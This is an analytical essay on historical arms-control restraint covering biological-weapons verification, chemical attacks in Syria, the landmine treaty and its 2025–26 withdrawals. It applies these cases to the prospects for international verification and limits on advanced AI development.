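Experts studied ways to verify the biological treaty in 1992 and 1993, and formal negotiations on a protocol began in January 1995. Some negotiators hoped to finish by late 1996, but the talks were still going in July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In a statement quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), it said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk". The negotiations stopped in August. Other governments shared the blame, including some that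 later called for the talks to resume.

The draft relied on declarations, routine visits and challenge inspections, much like the chemical treaty. These methods suit chemicals better because an army needs tonnes of them, so inspectors can look for large stocks and the plants that produce them. A small sample of bacteria can grow into a weapon in days, in equipment that also makes vaccines. Skill at restraining one technology did not carry over easily to a closely related one, even though the same diplomats often worked on both.

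The American objection also shows that verification can be much harder for a state to accept than the restraint itself. The United States had given up germ weapons in 1969 and did not want them back, but it refused to expose its defensive research and its drug companies' secrets to inspectors. This resembles the obstacle to inspections that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Separating biological weapons from chemical ones therefore had mixed results. It probably did not delay the chemical ban by much, since no such ban was likely until the Soviet Union admitted inspectors. Keeping the two together might well have left the world with no treaty on either until the 1990s, but a joint treaty written then would have had a better chance of including inspections for biological weapons. The displacement that critics feared may have happened with biological weapons, where governments already had a weak treaty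 and felt less need for a stronger one. In favour of Britain's choice, the convention gave governments a clear rule against biological weapons for those twenty years, though the Soviet Union's secret programme makes that benefit smaller than it looked at the time.

### Chemical attacks since 2012

The most severe recent test of the gas taboo came in Syria, where reports of chemical attacks began in late 2012. In August 2013 government forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin into suburbs of Damascus, killing hundreds of people, perhaps as many as 1,400. The war had already killed more than 100,000 people without prompting American military action, but Price points out that the use of chemical weapons led the United States to threaten air strikes. He also notes that the Reagan administration had played down Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, so a taboo restrains governments only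 if someone is willing to enforce it.

The threat worked up to a point. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 under Russian and American pressure and to avoid the strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. This was costly restraint, because Syria had long regarded these weapons as its answer to Israel's nuclear arsenal. Much of its willingness came from the threat of force, but the treaty provided the legal text and inspectors for removing the weapons during a civil war. Without them, governments could hardly have organised the work in a few months.

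Syria did not keep its promise. Its forces attacked towns with chlorine, and in April 2017 they used sarin again in Khan Shaykhun, killing about 90 people. The United States bombed the air base used for the attack, and in 2018 it joined Britain and France in striking other sites. OPCW members authorised the organisation's investigators to name those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Neither step ended the government's chemical programme. Rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024 for other reasons.

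The new Syrian government has cooperated with the inspectors. The OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, according to the Syrian state news agency's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Even with the strong inspection powers the treaty gave them, inspectors had not found all the weapons while the government was hiding them.

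Other violations have been smaller and harder to punish. The Islamic State group used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria, and North Korean agents killed their leader's half-brother with a nerve agent in Malaysia in 2017. Britain blames Russia for the 2018 nerve agent attack on a former spy in Salisbury. In July 2026, Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the fatal poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). The United States has also accused Russia of using a choking agent against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies these charges.

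The violators' denials suggest that they expect consequences if they are seen to use chemical weapons. But those consequences vary greatly with the violator's power. Syria faced missile strikes and lost most of its stockpile, while Russia, which has nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council, faced sanctions and the expulsion of its diplomats. A taboo that depends on stronger countries punishing violators therefore gives little protection against the strongest countries.

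### Biological verification talks in 2026

The biological treaty has 189 members but still no inspectors. In 2022 its members set up a working group on strengthening it, putting verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group is also discussing scientific advice, aid and national laws, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes progress toward creating a body to review new science, but sharp disagreement over export controls. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help someone build a weapon.

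By the end of the working group's ninth session on 21 August, delegates had fully or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, including almost all the text on verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The verification text is a limited step, because it describes what future discussions might cover and does not authorise laboratory inspections.

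The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) lists the final session for 7 to 11 December. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference that created the working group, warned in August that "the whole process risks imploding" if it fails. CBW Events reports that individual delegates were already wondering whether to work through another agreement instead. The obvious candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which covers investigations of alleged use and avoids the dispute over sharing technology.

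## The landmine ban, the treaties modelled on it, and the withdrawals

Unlike gas shells in 1899, antipersonnel landmines were already in almost every army's stores when campaigners set out to ban them in the early 1990s. These mines explode when someone steps on them or pulls a tripwire, and they can stay live for decades after a war. The campaigners drew on the stigma attached to gas, and they secured a treaty, the Ottawa Convention, in 1997. Many of them then campaigned against other weapons, so we can trace how far their success carried over. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several members decided they needed mines again, which has tested the treaty's durability.

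### Borrowing the stigma of gas

Six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Most governments then regarded mines as ordinary weapons that some armies used carelessly. The campaigners argued that the problem was the weapon itself, because no soldier decides when it goes off and a child collecting firewood can trigger it as easily as an enemy can.

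Price, the historian of the gas taboo, studied the campaign in 1998 and called its method "grafting", or attaching a new demand to a rule that people already accept. Armies already accepted that they must not attack civilians, and that some weapons cause more suffering than any military purpose can justify. Gas was the obvious precedent for a ban. According to E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War*, it was essential to the campaign's success that campaigners presented mines as indiscriminate and cruel, as others had presented chemical and biological weapons decades earlier.

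The campaigners also disputed that mines were useful. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a review of past wars, written by a retired British brigadier, which found little evidence that antipersonnel mines had made much difference to the outcomes. In the condition V ≤ pR + B, the campaign tried to lower V, the weapon's value, as well as raise B, the penalty for breaking the ban.

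The taboo against gas helped the campaign restrain the use of landmines, as the stepping-stone view predicts. It is hard to judge how much it helped, because mines were maiming thousands of people a year, and photographs of children with missing legs would have persuaded many people who had never thought about gas.

Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed only to restrict how armies used mines. That October, Canada invited any government that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997. Starting with willing states let governments write a treaty without exceptions, and no single country could block the text at the final talks in Oslo. The United States asked for an exception for the mines defending South Korea. The other governments refused, and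 the United States did not sign.

### Cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

Campaigners repeated this method with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and then act much like mines. After talks in the consensus forum failed in 2006, Norway started separate negotiations, and governments agreed on a ban in May 2008. Human Rights Watch and many other veterans of the landmine campaign took part.

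Several people moved from one campaign to the next. Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes helped lead the cluster munitions campaign and then founded Article 36, a British group that worked for the nuclear ban and against autonomous weapons. Mary Wareham worked on the landmine campaign in the 1990s and later became the first coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013.

Some of the landmine treaty's legal wording also carried over to later treaties. Its Article 20 lets a member leave on six months' notice, but a member at war when the six months end must stay until the war is over. Article 20 of the cluster munitions treaty has the same rule in the same words. The nuclear prohibition treaty of 2017 doubles the notice to twelve months and keeps a similar rule about wars.

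| Weapon | Where governments negotiated | Major military powers that joined | Major military powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Separate talks led by Canada | Britain, France, Germany, Japan | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Separate talks led by Norway | Britain, France, Germany, Japan | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel |
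| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | A United Nations conference that could vote | None | All nine nuclear-armed states and every NATO member |
| Autonomous weapons | Mainly the consensus forum, since 2014 | No treaty by the end of 2025 | No treaty by the end of 2025 |

Later bans clearly drew on the people, organisations, legal text and way of negotiating from earlier ones. But states that had accepted earlier bans were unwilling to give up a weapon that was important enough to them. Britain and France gave up landmines and cluster munitions but boycotted the talks on banning nuclear weapons.

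Norway's record shows this within a single government. Norway hosted the final landmine talks, led the cluster munitions process and, in 2013, under foreign minister Espen Barth Eide, held the first international conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. Few governments had more practice at this kind of restraint, but Norway refused to join the nuclear ban because it relies on NATO's nuclear weapons for its defence. *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026) reports that Norway observed the treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023, stayed away in 2025, and was absent again, with Eide back as foreign minister, when the first review conference opened on 30 November 2026.

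A supporter of the nuclear ban could fairly reply that the absence of nuclear-armed states in the first few years proves little, because the campaign aims to stigmatise the weapons over several decades. But the landmine campaign had won over Britain and France by the day its treaty opened for signature.

Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, reviewed campaigns from landmines to nuclear weapons and concluded that they need uncertainty about policy, a chance to redefine the problem, substantial resources and strategic partners. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, had plenty of uncertainty, but at the start they had no government in the role that Canada and Norway had played. They also had no large group of victims, and "autonomous" is harder to define than "landmine". A ban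 may not need victims, since governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 before any army had deployed them, but few armies badly wanted those lasers, while many now want autonomous drones. In December 2024, 166 countries voted at the United Nations for further talks on autonomous weapons, and three, including Russia, voted against.

The landmine campaign had some influence on the United States, which never joined the treaty. *Entrapping Gulliver* follows American landmine policy over 25 years and finds that successive administrations gradually accepted the campaigners' terms of debate. Officials who had conceded that mines harmed civilians came under pressure to look for alternatives. In 2014 the Obama administration gave up using antipersonnel mines outside Korea. The Trump administration lifted that limit in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. The war in Ukraine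 then overrode the stigma against mines, and in 2024 the Biden administration agreed to send them to Ukraine.

### Who gave up something by joining

Most members gave up little by joining the landmine ban. Canada and Britain did not expect a land invasion, and the treaty still allowed anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier sets off by hand. Many countries that feared an attack across a land border stayed out, including South Korea, India, Pakistan and Israel.

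Finland was an exception. It has a small population and a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, so mines were a cheap way to hold a long front with few soldiers. It joined only in January 2012, almost thirteen years after the treaty took effect, and then destroyed about a million mines. Poland joined at the end of the same year. The three Baltic states had joined between 2003 and 2005, around the time they entered NATO, when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely.

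Russia never joined the treaty, so Finland and Poland got no Russian promise in return for their own promises not to use mines. For these countries, pR was zero with respect to their main rival, and only B could keep them in the treaty once mines became valuable. The landmine treaty therefore measures B more directly than most arms agreements, where fear of losing the other side's restraint also helps keep countries in.

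### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No member of the landmine ban treaty had decided to leave before 2025, as Ichikawa (2025) noted with regret on behalf of the members in *Statement by the 22MSP President*. Five did so within two months that year. The United Nations, which keeps the treaty's records, circulated their official notices as *Estonia*, *Latvia*, *Lithuania*, *Finland* and *Poland* (all 2025).

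| Country | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war against Ukraine; mines could help to restrict an invasion |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | The same threat; mines add something that alternatives cannot replace |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | The same threat; mines slow an invader, strengthen barriers and frighten enemy troops |
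| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | The need to prepare for a long, large-scale war |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Threats from Russia and Belarus, which could exploit Polish restraint |

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes these withdrawals as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Poland gave the bluntest reason for leaving, complaining of "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". It withdrew even though it still considered that restraint moral.

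The main change was that these governments now valued mines more. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study of Finland by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes the reversal above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. It also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's population and economy. Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the Finnish army's inspector of engineers, said that information from Ukraine about mines and their effects was one reason for leaving, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026).

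Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, after giving notice on 6 September 2024. In the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), the government explained that it had been among the first to sign because it hoped the rest of the region would follow. It had never owned cluster munitions, so signing did not require it to give up any weapons. Not all of its neighbours signed, and Russia later used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine. Lithuania now thought it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools", and argued that newer cluster munitions leave fewer unexploded bombs.

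In this case, a government had acted on something close to the stepping-stone view and later reported that it had not worked. One exit may also make the next easier. Lithuania gave notice on landmines less than ten months after giving notice on cluster munitions, and the other four countries left the landmine treaty within weeks of each other. However, all five faced the same threat and consulted one another, so they might well have acted together even if Lithuania had stayed in the cluster munitions treaty.

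### Ukraine and the rule against leaving during a war

Ukraine, a member since the 2000s, could not leave the same way, because a withdrawal would take effect only after its war with Russia. Instead, on 18 July 2025 the United Nations received a one-sentence notice, circulated as the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), in which Ukraine said it had suspended the treaty the day before. Ukraine relied on the general international law of treaties. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) explains the motive as reciprocity, since Russia was using mines without being bound by a treaty ban and Ukraine did not want to fight at a disadvantage.

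The other members did not accept this. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that several sent objections to the United Nations. According to Mine Action Review, a meeting of the members affirmed in December 2025 that the treaty does not allow suspension. In *States Parties Affirm*, an official at Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and campaigns against them, argued that accepting the suspension would have given countries a way to drop their obligations in wartime, when civilians most need protection.

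Their decision kept the rule intact but probably did little to change Ukraine's conduct. UN News (2025) reports signs that Ukraine used new mines in 2024 and 2025, apparently laying some by drone, though the extent is unclear. If these reports are right, Ukraine used some of the mines before the notice.

The rule against leaving during a war was meant to hold members to the ban when they would be most tempted to break it. But a government that thinks it may be attacked in a few years has to leave while it is still at peace, or it will lose the chance. The five countries that withdrew had seen Ukraine's difficulty, so the rule may have encouraged the most threatened members to leave before a war began.

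### Why Norway stayed

Norway also borders Russia but has kept the ban. When the Baltic states and Poland announced their plans to withdraw in March 2025, Norwegian Foreign Minister Eide said that mines "have no place in modern warfare" and that disarmament treaties matter particularly in times of conflict, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Foreign Minister Eide on Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania, and Poland* (2025). Two weeks later, he told Reuters that Norway would not leave and that a global stigma against mines was worth keeping, Fouche reported.

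The Norwegian government maintained its position in the second half of 2026. On 6 August it promised 580 million kroner over four years for clearing mines, helping victims and strengthening the treaties, according to *Norway Strengthens Efforts Against Landmines and Explosives Globally* (2026). Eide said again that the rules "exist precisely to limit the use of such weapons in war". But Unge Høyre, the youth wing of the Conservative Party, had called for withdrawal in November 2025 in *Norge bør trekke seg fra Ottawakonvensjonen* (2025), pointing out that Norway, like the countries that left, borders Russia.

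The difference has two plausible explanations. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, a long way from its main cities, so mines are probably less useful to Norway than to Finland. Norway also has more to lose by leaving, because it hosted the talks that produced the treaty and has built part of its foreign policy and several large charities around clearing mines. The first explanation fits the easy-case view, and the second fits the claim that practising restraint raises B. Norway's case alone is not enough to tell which matters more, although its refusal to join the nuclear ban suggests that its commitment to disarmament has limits when its own defence is at stake.

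Sweden, another member, is under similar pressure. *Slutreplik* (2026), a reply to the head of the Swedish Red Cross in the Swedish officers' magazine Officerstidningen, called antipersonnel mines "a necessary evil" in land warfare.

### Did the ban lapse or hold?

The landmine treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Five members then left and Lebanon joined, bringing the total to 162, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). By this count, 97 per cent of the 166 members stayed in the treaty through the worst European war in eighty years.

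But most of those members had no new reason to want mines, so counting them exaggerates the strength of the ban. The members that border Russia and regard it as a threat are a better test. There were seven at the start of 2025. Five have left, Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, and only Norway still accepts it in full. Most of this small group abandoned the ban once mines became valuable, much as the easy-case view predicts. Lebanon's decision to join during an armed conflict is evidence against that view, but a country with many mines still in its soil and a weak army may gain more from help with clearance than it loses by not laying new ones.

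Defenders of the stepping-stone view can point out that states were slow to leave the treaty and that the ban has made it harder for Finland to rearm. More than three years passed between Russia's full-scale invasion and the first notice of withdrawal. Finland destroyed its old mines and now wants to buy a million new ones for about €100 million. Demokraatti reports that Finland can find few foreign suppliers, because most of its partners still belong to the treaty and cannot make or sell mines. Finland hopes that its own companies will begin production in 2028, six years after the invasion. Without the ban, it could have kept its old stock, which Mikkonen says can last more than fifty years in storage.

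Cooperation with allies has also become harder. Sweden interprets the treaty strictly, so its soldiers may not plan or conduct operations alongside Finnish antipersonnel mines, even though the two countries expect to defend the region together. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland's mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) describes the resulting legal risk for Swedish troops serving with NATO in Finland. In this case, other countries' restraint makes leaving the treaty less attractive, though no one intends it as a punishment.

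The consequences for Finland of leaving the landmine ban are real but modest. At about €100 a mine, its order comes to less than 2 per cent of its annual defence spending. The political consequences also seem to have been small. Other governments expressed regret, and Human Rights Watch counted at least 80,000 signatures on a petition against the withdrawals, but nobody imposed sanctions. Critics may also hold the reversal against Finland in other negotiations. Zaghloul (2026) makes that connection in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, though there is no sign yet that it has harmed Finland.

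Some restraint remains among the countries that left. Lithuania promised to fence and mark its minefields, record where the mines are, and begin clearing them as soon as fighting stops. It also said it would keep to the 1996 rules on how armies may use mines, which campaigners had rejected as too weak. As with the nuclear treaties, the less demanding agreement outlasted the more demanding one. Mikkonen says Finland will lay no live mines in peacetime.

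The scale of the planned production suggests that the military stigma against mines has largely gone in these countries. Norwegian People's Aid expects Poland to acquire nearly 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that Lithuania planned to start talks on buying or making mines as soon as it was free to do so. Raymond Johansen, who heads Norwegian People's Aid, still insists that antipersonnel mines have very little use in modern war and hit almost only civilians. If he is right, the ban's record looks worse, because governments abandoned it for a weapon with little military value.

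Casualty figures are weaker evidence about the effects of the withdrawals than news reports sometimes imply. Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) partly attributes this to new use, production and acquisition of mines. Half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria. Myanmar, which has never joined the treaty and where both the army and its opponents lay mines, had 1,891. Syria had 1,602, largely because people returned after the civil war to land full of old explosives, according to The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). None of the 2025 casualties can have come from new Finnish or Polish mines, because both countries were still in the treaty throughout that year.

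## What surveys of past technological restraint can show about advanced AI

Poison gas, germ weapons and landmines are well documented because governments argued about them for decades. Some researchers have searched more widely, listing technologies of any kind that people could have pursued but didn't, to learn whether anyone could hold back advanced AI if it proved too dangerous. Such lists can't show that one act of restraint led to another, so they bear only on whether past restraint is evidence that costly restraint is possible.

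### Two collections of forgone technologies

Matthijs Maas compiled the longer list. In an online comment, he said it had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more investigation. He also rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well it would transfer to AI, and he called these ratings subjective.

The examples in his Verfassungsblog essay vary widely. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

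The research group AI Impacts used a narrower rule in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It counted a technology as a "resisted temptation" only if concern about harm outweighed a strong incentive to pursue it, and the harm would not soon have fallen on the people deciding. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, studied three cases in detail. Others on the list, such as airships and fracking, are candidates that nobody there has investigated.

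| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even small experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Bans, local opposition and expensive safety rules |
| Challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine) for COVID-19 | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards and medical norms |

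*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' summary of the project, gives rough figures. It puts the cost of forgoing nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases, and the overall stakes at hundreds of billions to trillions. For comparison, it put annual AI funding at about $100 billion in 2023, a figure that is now far too low.

### What the people who held back gave up

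A technology can be worth much more to the world than to the person deciding whether to pursue it. For example, an earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more from it. AI Impacts says it is unclear who could have captured the value in the cases it surveyed, so the real temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. It calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

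This caveat matters less for geoengineering. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. A country that received a tenth of the lowest estimated benefit would gain $100 billion a year for at most $10 billion. But most of that benefit is decades away, and AI Impacts isn't surprised that nobody has deployed geoengineering while the costs of warming are still fairly low. Governments' restraint has been cheap so far because they have given up research rather than trillions of dollars.

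The people who decided whether to allow challenge trials had little to gain from approving them. Members of an ethics board take the blame if a volunteer dies, but get little credit if a trial speeds up a vaccine. This suggests that giving the decision to people who don't benefit from going ahead would make restraint easier. Governments could set up similar boards for AI, although a government that feared losing a war might overrule them.

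Nuclear power is the best evidence of the three. Switching from coal to nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, according to AI Impacts, and some of that money would go to identifiable companies and customers. Yet American safety rules raised the cost of building plants about tenfold, and Italy banned nuclear power. But both countries could burn coal or gas instead, and Italy could buy electricity from France. They also didn't fall behind a military rival by going without reactors.

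### Removing the impractical cases

Many of the technologies on Maas's list were impractical or obsolete. Excalibur, an American plan for a space laser powered by a nuclear explosion, never worked. The United States gave up on reflecting radio signals off a belt of copper needles in orbit, but communications satellites did the job better. The flying shuttle and the English sawmills don't count as restraint, if that means deciding to forgo something, because the weavers hadn't thought of the shuttle and the sawmill investors thought they had no choice.

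Maas says some projects ended because officials thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of political instability or infighting. Concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure seems to have driven restraint in only "a few cases". Those few cases matter far more than the other 150 or so for judging whether governments can give up something they prize.

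Some of the abandoned nuclear weapons programmes belong in this smaller group. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, and South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes under American pressure. Many officials in all three governments had wanted the weapons. But South Africa's main military threats were fading, and South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection. The great powers that competed for global influence after 1945 all built nuclear weapons, and they are the closest match for the countries now leading in AI.

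Even a carefully pruned list can't show how often people resist temptation, because neither survey counted the temptations that people gave in to. Suppose ten cases of costly restraint remain. People resisted half the time if they faced 20 comparable temptations, but only 1 per cent of the time if they faced 1,000. Maas argues that his list is probably too short, because unbuilt technologies leave few records. He is likely right, but the technologies with the fewest records may be those that people dropped early because they saw little value in them, so a complete list might mostly add cases where restraint was easy.

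The surveys are more useful as evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is valuable. A single clear exception is enough to disprove that claim, and nuclear power comes close to being one. The surveys don't show how likely governments would be to hold back AI.

### Which past technologies resemble AI

A forecast based on history depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar. Someone who compares AI with nuclear power will be more hopeful about restraint than someone who compares it with nuclear weapons.

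| Technology | Profitable along the way? | Military advantage | Main investors | Can outsiders recognise forbidden work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No | Very large | Governments | Often, from special materials and plants |
| Nuclear power | Yes, once a plant runs | Small | Governments and electricity companies | Yes |
| Geoengineering | No | Small | Very few | Yes, at large scale |
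| Advanced AI | Yes, companies sell each new model | Potentially very large | Mostly private companies | With difficulty |

AI attracts militaries, as nuclear weapons do, but it also has a civilian market. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged these conditions absent or weaker for AI. Public attitudes may now be less of an obstacle to restraint, since Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks it plausible that the public in the United States and Britain would support limits.

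The nuclear comparison offers little encouragement that rivals will act early. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons people draw from that comparison, cites work describing the years just after the Second World War as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. The discussions failed, but the review finds some value in them because radical proposals can widen the range of policies people consider. It also cites a warning that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A freeze on AI development could easily lock in such a lead.

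Permitted and forbidden AI work can look alike. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant becomes recognisable early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Limits on research raise the same problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement under which companies would stop research on more capable models but could still run existing ones for customers. Inspectors would find the same engineers at the same computers as before and would have to work out whether their work was permitted.

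AI models are also easy to copy. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone, so rivals can't verify the destruction of a trained model as the superpowers could by watching each other destroy missiles. Restraint therefore works best before a dangerous model exists, but that is also when governments are least sure of the danger.

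Partial success may not be enough for advanced AI. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, but AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. They consider a similar record unacceptable for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks.

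In other respects AI is easier to control than germ weapons. A handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models.

What a government gives up through restraint also depends on what its leaders believe. A government that expected superintelligence to escape its control would see little value in building it, so V in the condition V ≤ pR + B could be close to zero or negative. Scher and colleagues expect political will to follow once leaders understand the danger. But leaders may doubt the danger and see a large, immediate advantage in building it. AI Impacts excludes restraint that people practise to protect themselves from an imminent danger, so its cases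 provide little evidence about self-protection, which might be the most important motive for restraint in AI.

### What transfers from easier cases

Scher and colleagues list historical precedents for each article of their draft treaty. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a government ten days to answer another's concerns, and the draft shortens this to five. They explain that a precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". This sensibly limits what easy cases prove, and it concedes much of the easy-case view.

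Even on feasibility, past treaties offer only partial evidence about advanced AI. They include many precedents for deadlines and committees, but few for the term that would burden a departing country most. Like the ABM Treaty, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets a country leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. But during the 12 months' notice, the country must give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily found in past treaties.

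A more surprising lesson from AI Impacts is that early restraint can keep a technology from becoming tempting. Nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. Nuclear power stayed expensive, so people had less reason to use it. Limits on selling AI might similarly slow its improvement by reducing revenue and practical experience. AI Impacts is very uncertain about this, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems without deploying them widely.

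### Proposals to build verification before agreeing limits

Several recent proposals would prepare for restraint without requiring it yet. Barnett's plan for tracking and monitoring chips includes chips that must report their location to keep working. It would also reduce direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Governments would also require companies to report their models' abilities, and would exchange information with rivals about where major data centres are. Scher and colleagues add a direct line between American and Chinese officials and trial inspections using satellite data.

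Barnett's best argument for acting first is that political obstacles can disappear faster than technical ones. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Ten are technical, such as chips spreading until no one can track them, and he considers only one of those readily reversible. Five are political, and he considers three of them reversible, including a refusal to accept international inspections. A frightened government could agree to inspections within weeks, but it couldn't quickly find a million untracked chips.

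Verification built early can also go out of date as algorithms improve. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, a threefold gain each year, inspectors who began by watching clusters of 10,000 chips would need to watch clusters of about 41 after five years to guard against the same AI capability. This is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. It also means that verification capacity alone may be outdated before governments are willing to use it.

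The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, also allows time for preparation. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres during the pause, and the six years before it would give both countries time to develop and practise these checks. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as a "verified slowdown", which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

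In Gan's illustrative model, cooperation lasts about 19 months, much less than the planned five-year pause. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, because they gain more from continuing. That is still less than half the planned length, so the scenario would need much cheaper monitoring, faster responses to cheating or a larger shared benefit than Gan assumed.

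### How an agreement would end

Governments may be more willing to accept limits if they know how the limits could end. Finke examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most dealt instead with a country that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

Finke proposes an initial five-year limit on AI training. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. The plan resembles the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which began with research, except that Finke would restrict AI development from the start. One drawback of a fixed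 end date is that companies that expected the limit to lapse could spend the five years preparing to race.

The two proposals differ sharply on withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because a country outside the agreement might build a leading data centre in about that time. Easy withdrawal might persuade more governments to join. But Finke assumes that members can't shut down one another's AI projects and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. B in the condition would therefore consist mostly of reputation, which did little to keep Finland and Poland in the landmine treaty.

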